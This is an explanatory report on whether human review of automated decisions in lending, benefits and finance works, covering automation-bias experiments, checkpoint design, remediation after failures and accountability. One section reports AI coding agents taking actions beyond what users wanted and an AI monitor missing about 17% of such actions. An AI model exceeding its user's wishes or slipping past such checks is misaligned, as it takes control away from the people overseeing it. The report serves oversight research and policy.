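An order to stop can harm a business more than a fine because it disrupts current operations. In the Berlin case, a solar company ran automatic credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The FCA's restriction on high-risk accounts at Starling was still in place three years after it was imposed. If a lender used software to refuse thousands of applications a day, a ban would force it to hire staff immediately or stop accepting new customers.

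Whether a missing review invalidates a decision depends on national law and on who made the decision. In England, judges can cancel an unlawful decision by a public body, but they must normally refuse to do so if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. Judges therefore give some weight to an argument that regulators reject, that the result would have been the same anyway. A private company's refusal of a loan is harder to undo, because a court that cancels the refusal does not grant the loan, and the applicant may get only a new decision.

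Compensation claims usually come after a regulator's finding, which gives claimants evidence they could not easily have collected themselves. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action against Uber on behalf of drivers. Each driver's lost earnings may be small, but the total could be large if the suspensions affected many thousands of people.

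European law has no general duty for organisations to report a missing review. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline applies to breaches of data security, such as leaks. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but it is not yet settled whether a missing review counts as such a breach.

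Financial firms in Britain have less room for doubt about when to report a problem, because they must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told. Starling reported the screening fault 17 days after finding it. It took longer to report an earlier fault, discovered in July 2022, that let customers it had removed over financial crime concerns open new accounts. Staff fixed that fault within a day, but the bank did not tell the FCA for more than a month. The FCA later wrote that it was disappointed by the delay.

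## What makes a checkpoint hold, and what should follow when one has failed?

A reviewer can stop a wrong decision only if she has the means and the motivation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) divides this into four conditions. Causal power means she can change the outcome. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the case and the system to recognise a problem and identify what would fix it. Self-control means she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which is hard if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to hold her attention. Fitting intentions mean she wants to prevent harm and has no stronger competing aim.

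Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions are useful because each one, when unmet, needs a different repair. For example, training won't help a credit officer whose refusals are sent before she opens the file.

| Condition | How the credit officer can lack it | Measures that may help |
|---|---|---|
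| Causal power | The letter leaves without her | A gate that holds unreviewed decisions; authority to stop the system |
| Epistemic access | She sees only "9%, refuse" | The full file and time to read it; her own judgement before the AI's |
| Self-control | Her attention drifts after 100 files | Caseload limits; varied work; prompts that make her pause |
| Fitting intentions | Her manager rewards only cleared files | Protection for overrides; rotation; a second reviewer |

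### A gate that holds unreviewed decisions

In the loan pipeline, the gate belongs just before the bank sends its notice to the applicant. The letter program checks for a review record that would pass reconciliation. If there is none, the program holds the letter and alerts a supervisor. When the 48-hour timer runs out, the file moves to another officer.

The gate has to be in the letter program because a routing fault can keep a case out of the review program. The bank also has to stop scripts from creating review records and control who can switch the gate off. An engineer who disables the gate for maintenance and forgets to restore it creates a new bypass. Switching it off should therefore require two people, and the gate should switch back on automatically after a set time.

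This measure needs little experimental support, because the program cannot send a letter without a review record. The bank can use test cases to check that it built the gate correctly. However, the gate does not prevent reviews that are done in name only.

The gate delays decisions. A queue that grows by ten files a day holds 600 after 60 working days. If the officers review 100 a day, a new applicant then waits six days for an answer. Applicants face this delay until the bank hires more officers.

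Where people need a quick answer, granting a request provisionally may do less harm than holding it for review. Suppose 100 benefit claims of €200 a week wait three weeks for review, and ten of the claimants will turn out to be ineligible. Paying everyone in the meantime would give €6,000 to the ineligible ten, while holding every claim would leave 90 eligible people without €600 each. An insurer could likewise keep paying for a nursing facility until a physician has reviewed the case. Paying first also gives the organisation a reason to review quickly, because it bears the expense of any delay.

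Provisional grants suit some decisions better than others. A bank that lends €12,000 provisionally may never get it back, so it might instead review urgent applications first. A benefits office has to tell claimants at the start whether they must repay the money if the review goes against them, or the grant may become an unexpected debt. The ICO also suggests preparing a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers repair the AI system.

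### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may adjust their own judgement to fit it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in an online experiment to judge three fictional defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI. Half gave their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half afterwards. The AI was wrong about only one defendant. For that defendant, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards.

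Most of the advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% chose the right one. The figure in the other group was 34.2%, a difference that chance could explain. A bank that records the officer's view and then lets her replace it may therefore gain little. It could instead keep her original answer and send the file to a colleague whenever she and the model disagree. This is an inference from the results, as Agudo and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

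Seeing the AI's assessment first helps when the AI is right. In the two cases where it was, 63.2% of people who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found a similar disadvantage to answering first among 70 American doctors who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Overall scores were 85% when the doctors saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher.

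The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so the trial mainly measured how doctors use good advice. It is weaker evidence of whether they would catch bad advice, which is a checkpoint's purpose. Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI seemed to adapt its supposedly independent analysis to the answers the doctors had pasted in. If a bank wants two independent opinions, it also has to keep the officer's view from the model.

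Answering first took the doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. The one-minute difference could have been due to chance. At a benefits office with 10,000 cases a month, an extra minute per case adds up to about 167 hours, which is more time than a single caseworker can spend on reviews.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

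Asking for the reviewer's own answer is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

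When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function and 49% for people without any AI. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the meals, both groups with AI did about equally well, and better than people without it.

Participants who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a staff satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs. Forcing functions can also make people reject good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, and they do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk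 of violence.

Requiring written reasons looks more promising. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only had to choose. The students who gave reasons accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the others (86% against 81%).

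These students had to explain acceptances as well as rejections. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, only rejections required extra work, and people let more errors through. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. A bank that wants reasons should therefore ask its officers to explain both acceptances and rejections.

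The 129 students did this once, in class, and Tao and colleagues found many of their justifications superficial. An officer who has to write 140 justifications a day will probably do worse, which is a reason to ask for them only in a random sample of files.

### Time, evidence and tolerable work

A caseload limit is the most direct way to give reviewers time, and the ICO expects organisations to set manageable caseloads. But a limit is expensive. The benefits office would need eight caseworkers instead of four to give all 10,000 cases a full review. Otherwise it would have to take on fewer cases or let people wait.

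The office has to find its own limit by timing careful reviews and measuring how many seeded cases reviewers catch at different workloads, because experiments do not show where to set it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not significantly change how often automation bias occurred, but it seemed to make the effects worse.

Better tools can save some of that time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking whether a court could rule against someone who had not responded to a claim. With its help, they checked the legal requirements 6.0% more accurately and over 25% faster. The assistant supplied citations that reviewers could verify. But it is another AI system, and reviewers could trust it too much as well.

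Extra time will not help much if the work is tedious. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They said they wanted clearer responsibilities, a better understanding of the AI, a meaningful part in the grading and contact with colleagues. The workshops did not measure whether any of these changes would improve error detection.

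### Second reviewers and institutional distrust

A second reviewer can catch what a colleague missed. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review keeps one reviewer's decision from influencing the other's, but it takes twice the reviewing time.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 40% of wrong refusals, and either can stop a case. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16%. But if half of the errors each one misses can't be detected from the file, both will miss those, and together they will miss 25%, assuming their other mistakes are independent. A bank may decide that a second reviewer is worth paying for only in the decisions that can do the most damage.

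Sharing a task can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment at Meta, where programmers could assign a code change to a whole team for review. When the company's software picked one suitable reviewer at random, changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers did not spend significantly less time on each one. The experiment measured speed rather than errors caught, but it is still a reason to give two reviewers separate tasks, each assigned by name.

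The case for protecting staff who override the AI rests mainly on argument and on examples such as the Polish job centres. A bank could judge an override by the evidence the officer had at the time, even if the customer later defaults, and examine decisions to accept the AI's recommendation just as strictly.

Someone also needs the power to stop the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes separate layers of oversight and applies them to a hiring system that transcribes some applicants' interviews less accurately than others'. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and make their own. Staff who oversee the whole system and those responsible for compliance can switch the evaluation off. This proposal is also untested.

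The legal scholar Johann Laux goes further and assumes that reviewers and institutions may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. He calls his approach "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory in which institutions earn trust by preparing for such failings. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

- Organisations justify in writing why they need the system.
- People in oversight roles serve limited terms or rotate.
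- Several people share oversight decisions.
- Each oversight body has a narrow remit.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- Organisations disclose how oversight works, including the results of any tests.

Rotating staff makes it harder for an auditor to grow close to the company she audits, or for a reviewer to settle into a habit of approval. It also leaves them with less experience in each post. If officers change posts every six months and need two months to learn the work, they spend a third of their time learning it. The case for rotation rests on incentives, so an organisation that tries it should measure whether its reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

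### When a failure comes to light

An Australian welfare scheme did not build a legally required checkpoint into its process. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers can lose their income support if they repeatedly fail to meet its obligations. From April 2022, the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. The Australian Computer Society reports that the computer system still cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and that officials did not separately decide whether to cancel them.

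Cancellations of income support affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found these cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework*.

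An organisation that discovers such a failure should first stop more unreviewed decisions from taking effect. It can hold decisions at the checkpoint, move cases to manual processing or make provisional grants. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* dates the pause in cancellations under a related provision, which had affected another 45 people, to 24 September 2024. Jobseekers then kept their payments while officials examined the problem.

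Next, the organisation should save the evidence before engineers repair the fault, by suspending automatic deletion and copying the logs, letters, routing rules and model versions. A bank that corrects its routing rule without keeping the old one may not be able to tell which refusals the old rule diverted.

The bank can then work out the period and the people affected. For a bypass, it matches past letters against review records and looks for the change that caused the gap. It should also search the period before that change, because an earlier fault may have had the same effect. A nominal review rarely has a clear starting date, so the bank may have to recheck a sample of confirmations from each month, moving backwards until the results look normal.

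A correction can grow far beyond the first count once an agency examines the rest of its process. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (October 2026) reported that the Australian government had invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, about 50 times the total of 1,009 from the two provisions. The larger figure probably covers other faults, so it does not prove that the first count was wrong.

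### Looking back at past decisions

In the look-back, reviewers who had no part in the original decisions decide the cases again. They should see neither the old result nor the AI's proposal, since either could influence them, as the wrong assessments influenced people in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues. Another employee then compares the old and new decisions. The reviewers need the file as it stood at the time and anything the affected person can add, such as the electrician's explanation of her second account.

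Suppose the bank finds 2,000 unreviewed refusals. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 500 hours, or about 21 working days for four officers who each spend six hours a day on the task. They can't also keep up with new applications, so the bank has to bring in more staff or slow its intake. It should first check the refusals of the people whom delay harms most.

When the evidence no longer exists, the organisation needs a rule for doubtful cases. It should normally decide them against itself if its own records are missing. Michigan did something similar when it reversed fraud findings for which employers could not supply weekly wage figures.

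Correcting a decision means repairing its effects as well as changing the record. A benefits office may owe back payments, and a bank may have to reopen an application on the terms it offered at the time. If either passed the wrong result to another organisation, that organisation needs the correction too. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions cancelled almost 200 penalties from 2023 to 2025 and repaid the money, citing procedural errors as well as "insufficient evidence" (Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026)).

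Deciding compensation means asking what would have happened with a proper review. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) planned to focus on the people most likely to have suffered a loss. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, it would consider whether, when the cancellation took effect, a person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or received another government payment. This would direct money towards people who needed the cancelled payment.

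DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework compensation process* explains that people have to submit a claim for compensation after receiving an invitation. Anyone who has moved, distrusts the agency or cannot face another form may get nothing. Where the agency's records already show what it owes, it could pay without a claim and keep the claims process for losses they don't show, such as a missed rent payment.

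The organisation also has to tell the people affected and any regulator it must report to. It should send each affected person a letter explaining what went wrong, whether the decision has changed and how to supply missing facts. People whose outcome has not changed should get a letter too, because they may know something the new reviewer did not.

The look-back is the least developed part of practice. Michigan's re-examination and Starling's rescreening show that organisations can recheck tens of thousands of decisions or more, but they don't show whether another method would have found more errors. The case for blind reviewers comes from experiments on judgement, not from comparisons between real look-backs. Outside scrutiny can help. For example, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigates the Australian remediation itself.

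### Finding the cause without blaming the last reviewer

After a failure, the person who clicked "confirm" is the easiest to blame, because their name is in the log. The EDPS compares this with blaming "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from an airline. It recommends asking why the system let so many alerts build up, as well as why the operator missed one.

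The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out help to decide how much responsibility a reviewer bears. In their account, which they caution is not a legal definition, someone is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An officer with 140 files and nine seconds for each may lack at least one of these. People in her position may also feel that they lack them. In a study of oversight described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less informed, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

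When a checkpoint fails, much of the cause may lie with the deployer. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the bias also depends on motivation, organisation and context, which the deployer controls. An investigation therefore has to cover staffing, targets and earlier warnings as well as the screen the reviewer used.

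An employer can fairly hold an officer responsible if she had the time, the file and the authority she needed, and still pasted the same reason into 200 cases. Comparing officers' results on seeded cases helps to show whether the fault lies with one officer or with the way the review is set up. If all the officers miss about the same share, replacing one of them will change little.

Before restarting the process, the organisation should test the repair with cases that ought to reach a reviewer and cases that contain known errors. DEWR announced on 19 October 2026 that its paused powers to cancel payments would return a week later. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that the department had not adequately shown how its new process would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. Officials had cancelled more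 than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. At that volume, if 1% of decisions went unreviewed, about 800 payments a year would be affected.

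## Can human review be required when AI decides faster than people can check?

A law can require a person to review every loan refusal, because an applicant can wait a day for an answer. The same rule would stop an AI trading program from working, since it can place and cancel an order before anyone could read it. Many decisions fall between these two, and people could still check them if organisations were willing to pay for the reviews.

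Volume and speed cause separate problems. Suppose a benefits office has just enough caseworkers to give every case the six minutes it needs. If the number of decisions doubles each year and the caseworkers' hours stay the same, they have 45 seconds per case after three years and 11 seconds after five. The office can solve this by hiring, though by the third year it would need eight times as many caseworkers. Hiring more reviewers doesn't remove the delay that each check adds. If a shopping agent, a program that finds and buys goods for a customer, completes a purchase in two seconds, adding a one-minute check makes the purchase take 31 times as long.

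### How much UK finance has automated

Most British financial firms that answered a recent survey use AI agents, but very few let them act freely. The Bank of England and the FCA received responses from 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105. A firm can appear in more than one row.

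| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. For now, most of these firms could still have a person check such decisions. But the survey relies on firms' own descriptions, and the ICO's recruitment study suggests that organisations often mistake automated decisions for human ones. The third row also depends on human approvals, and the figures do not measure how carefully people give them.

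A June survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict these results. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently. An agent that acts within fixed rules could count as autonomous in the Alliance's survey but fall into the second row of the other.

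The British survey's findings on supervision are more worrying. Although 94% of the firms had a company-wide AI policy or standard, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Many firms that want to replace review of individual decisions with monitoring would therefore have to set up the monitoring first.

### The case for reviewing each decision

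The speed of AI decisions can be a reason to require human review. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that the scale and speed of AI mean harm may happen very quickly and to huge numbers of people. A faulty credit model can wrongly refuse 2,000 people in an afternoon, while a careless credit officer who handles 24 files a day would need about four months to do the same.

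*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough. The reviewer should have enough knowledge and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

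Data protection regulators emphasise fairness to each person. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO accepts that employers buy recruitment software to reduce human labour, but it still expects human involvement for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". If a model wrongly scores a candidate because her career is unusual, its high average accuracy doesn't help her, and she needs a person to read her application.

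Supporters of individual review can also reply that when people say it doesn't scale, they often mean it costs more than they want to spend. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 loans a year and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 25,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 19 officers who each review files for six hours a day, 220 days a year. If each officer costs the bank €60,000 a year, each review costs about €11. A large lender can afford that, and could pass the cost on to borrowers.

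The money buys only the time to read, however, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that 19 officers with enough time would catch most of the model's errors. As well as human review, the committee wants a dedicated AI law under which high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Organisations would also have to disclose and explain any use of AI that significantly affects people. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

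### The case for limits and accountability

In a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that financial regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous AI agents (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She also said that relying on a human in the loop for all of the agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Reuters journalist Seers (2026) described this as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

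Other officials had already expressed doubts. Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that in May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop.

Breeden was talking about reviewing "all" the actions of agents that trade or shop. She did not propose that banks stop reviewing loan refusals, so her speech is weak support for a lender that wants to stop using credit officers. Her point is hard to dispute for trading and payments, because having a person approve every step would remove the reason for using an agent.

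Her alternatives include automatic limits. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of execution boundaries, which separate an AI model's reasoning from the actions the surrounding software will carry out. For example, a model might choose what to buy, while an ordinary program checks every payment and blocks any above £200 or to an unknown recipient.

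The Citigroup case supports this approach, because a hard block would have stopped the mistaken order and the pop-up warnings did not.

But a limit catches only errors that someone can describe in advance. An order for $444 billion is obviously wrong, whereas the electrician's mistaken refusal looks like any other refusal. Limits are therefore a better substitute for review in payments and trading than in judgements about people.

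The consortium's members, mostly from banks and technology companies, observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop even though it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, or simulating bad outcomes and unexpected data in advance. Their views are not the Bank's policy, and many of their employers would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

A firm that saves money on review under this approach may have to pay for it later, when the evidence is harder to find. In a 2024 speech quoted in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, Breeden herself asked what would happen if people challenged AI decisions in court after a few years and "mass redress" became necessary. Australia has already faced that question with Robodebt.

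### Green's challenge

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, though the evidence suggested they could not. He concluded that such policies make flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt those systems more readily and can blame the employee overseeing them when something goes wrong.

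Green proposes that institutions justify their systems before using them. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Under this proposal, the benefits office would test its caseworkers before launch. If they caught only 35% of the seeded errors, the office could not present their review as an adequate safeguard. It would have to improve the software or the review, or abandon the project.

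Robodebt shows why the order matters. Staff could have checked every debt notice against the scheme's own rules and still sent out unlawful debts. A public justification would have made the government lawyers' early warning much harder to ignore.

Crootof and colleagues offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). As Crick explains, they point out that people in automated systems may correct errors, justify decisions, take responsibility, slow a process down or deal with the person affected. A caseworker who misses most of the software's errors might still give a claimant a useful chance to explain herself, so poor error detection alone doesn't prove that the caseworker should be removed. But lawmakers then need to specify the caseworker's purpose, because listening to claimants requires different powers and training from catching errors.

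The same scholars also warn, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with slow people holding up a fast system and an inflexible system preventing people from using their judgement.

Johann Laux accepts that individual reviewers are fallible, but he would design the institution around their weaknesses. His principle of institutionalised distrust calls for rotation and shared decisions. Laux and Green both make the institution responsible for oversight that works, but Laux is more hopeful about improving the oversight, while Green wants proof that it works before the system starts. The case for Laux's measures still rests mostly on argument, so an organisation that adopted them would have trouble meeting Green's standard of evidence without running its own tests.

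Green's claim about what people cannot do is also too broad for some tasks. The participants who checked emissions figures caught most of the swapped digits but missed most errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot. An agency can't tell from general research which kind of error its own staff will face, and this makes his demand for evidence more useful.

It is harder to decide what to compare the system with. Caseworkers without software make mistakes too, and nobody asks an agency to justify the process it already has. If a new system wrongly refuses 4% of claims and the old process wrongly refused 7%, blocking the system because reviewers catch few of its errors would leave more claimants wrongly refused. A fair test would examine both processes the same way.

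Green wrote about governments, and a private bank has no electorate to approve its credit model. The prior approval that the Joint Committee recommends could substitute for democratic approval, although a decision by an expert regulator would involve less public debate than Green has in mind.

### Can a sample protect everyone else?

An organisation that cannot review every decision may propose to check a sample. The ICO's draft guidance treats the unchecked decisions as having no meaningful human involvement, and the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may be affected by errors nobody finds. Sampling can still protect people from a sudden breakdown if the checks happen before the decisions take effect.

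Suppose a bank holds each day's 2,000 refusals until its officers have checked 100 at random. If they find five errors or fewer, the bank releases the batch. Otherwise, it investigates. At the usual error rate of 2%, it will investigate on about one day in 65. If a faulty data feed raises the rate to 10%, the officers have a 94% chance of stopping the batch on the first day.

On a normal day, though, 40 of the refusals are wrong. The officers find about two, and the other 38 are sent. The sample does not protect the people who receive them.

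These figures assume that the officers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 35%, the chance of stopping the faulty batch falls from 94% to about 14%. Sampling therefore depends on good reviewers as much as individual review does, but it takes much less of their time. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing the sample takes 25 hours a day, compared with 500 for all 2,000 files. The bank could double the time per file and still save 450 hours a day.

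Reviewing a sample of decisions can reasonably replace reviewing all of them when the aim is to control a system's average quality, but it can't satisfy a right that belongs to each applicant. In Britain, a bank can often automate decisions openly and have people review a sample, but it can't describe the 1,900 refusals that nobody checked as human decisions.

Alex Sobel, the Joint Committee's chair, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement of the committee's report, that people should know when organisations use AI in decisions that affect them. An applicant who knows that no one read her file has a reason to challenge the refusal, but she may assume she has nothing to add if the letter implies that an officer considered her file.

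### Can another AI do the checking?

When people must approve every step an AI agent takes, approval can become a habit. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic saw a risk of "approval fatigue" and built a second AI model to check the agent's actions in the user's place.

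In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, and we can't tell from it whether a tired user would have caught more.

Experienced users also seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic reported in February that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This is encouraging for Breeden's approach, but these users were supervising work they had requested themselves, and a credit officer has less reason to notice when a stranger is wrongly refused.

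An AI monitor may be most useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose the benefits office's software makes 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones, so caseworkers review 320 wrong decisions and 480 correct ones. At six minutes each, this takes 80 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to review every decision. Errors also make up 40% of the files they read instead of 4%, which should make them easier to spot, since experiments have found that people miss targets more often when they are rare.

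The other 80 errors never reach a caseworker. If the monitor was trained on the same data as the original software, both systems may make these errors, such as assessing self-employed people's income incorrectly. The office would have to check a random sample of the unflagged decisions to find out. It also shouldn't assume the monitor will keep catching 80% of errors, since the software and the claims will change.

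Under the data protection rules, the 9,200 unflagged decisions still have no human involvement. A second program can make them safer, but the law does not treat it as a person. If it did, a company could avoid the limits on automated decisions by automating the review as well.

Monitoring technology is also not yet mature. In March 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on practitioner workshops and a review of research. It described a lack of common standards and methods, logs scattered across systems, and difficulty in expanding human monitoring as quickly as organisations introduce AI. The last difficulty repeats the original problem of people being unable to keep up with AI, because someone has to read the monitoring system's alerts.

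The Bank of England's minutes describe errors that spread gradually across firms and may show up only when someone compares them. If five lenders buy the same credit model and all refuse the electrician, each lender's records may look normal, but a regulator comparing all five could see that they were refusing the same kind of applicant.

### Can a senior manager answer for decisions nobody examined?

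British financial regulation already makes named people responsible for work they do not personally check. Under the senior managers regime, a regulator can fine or ban a manager if her firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had left customers unable to use their accounts. It penalised him for not ensuring that TSB properly supervised the supplier that ran the new system.

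A manager can take responsibility for a credit model in the same way. She can decide which cases it handles, set its limits, demand tests and stop it. Her career then depends on whether the controls work, which gives her a stronger motive to make them work than a general company policy would. She also has more power to change the system than an officer with 140 files a day, so it is fairer to hold her responsible.

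Human review is harder when firms get their AI from outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey rated as highly material, and that 34% of respondents saw limited transparency as a constraint on using outside systems. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary on a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, says firms and vendors still disagree about who is accountable, although regulators' established standard is that the firm is. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful developers can pass liability to deployers who are less able to identify the risks. A manager can reasonably answer for choosing a model she could not inspect, even though she can't explain its mistakes.

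This kind of accountability also requires someone to discover the failure. If most unreviewed decisions are correct, a manager could leave a broken checkpoint in place for years without consequences. Holding her responsible is much more effective if the regulator can see the results of seeded cases and compare decisions with reviews, and if she knows the regulator will do so.

The manager can explain to a regulator why the bank trusted its model, but the electrician wants to know why the bank refused her loan. In 2018 work on human control that Crick summarises, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's behaviour be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A manager who has never seen the loan file can meet that requirement for the system as a whole, but someone still has to look at the electrician's transactions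 and be able to change the decision.

A bank that openly automates refusals therefore still needs officers to review challenges. If it refuses 2,000 applicants a day and 5% object, the officers have 100 files to read, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. That is manageable, but objections will rise with the number of decisions. If the bank doubles its lending without adding officers, the queue will move from the original decisions to the appeals.
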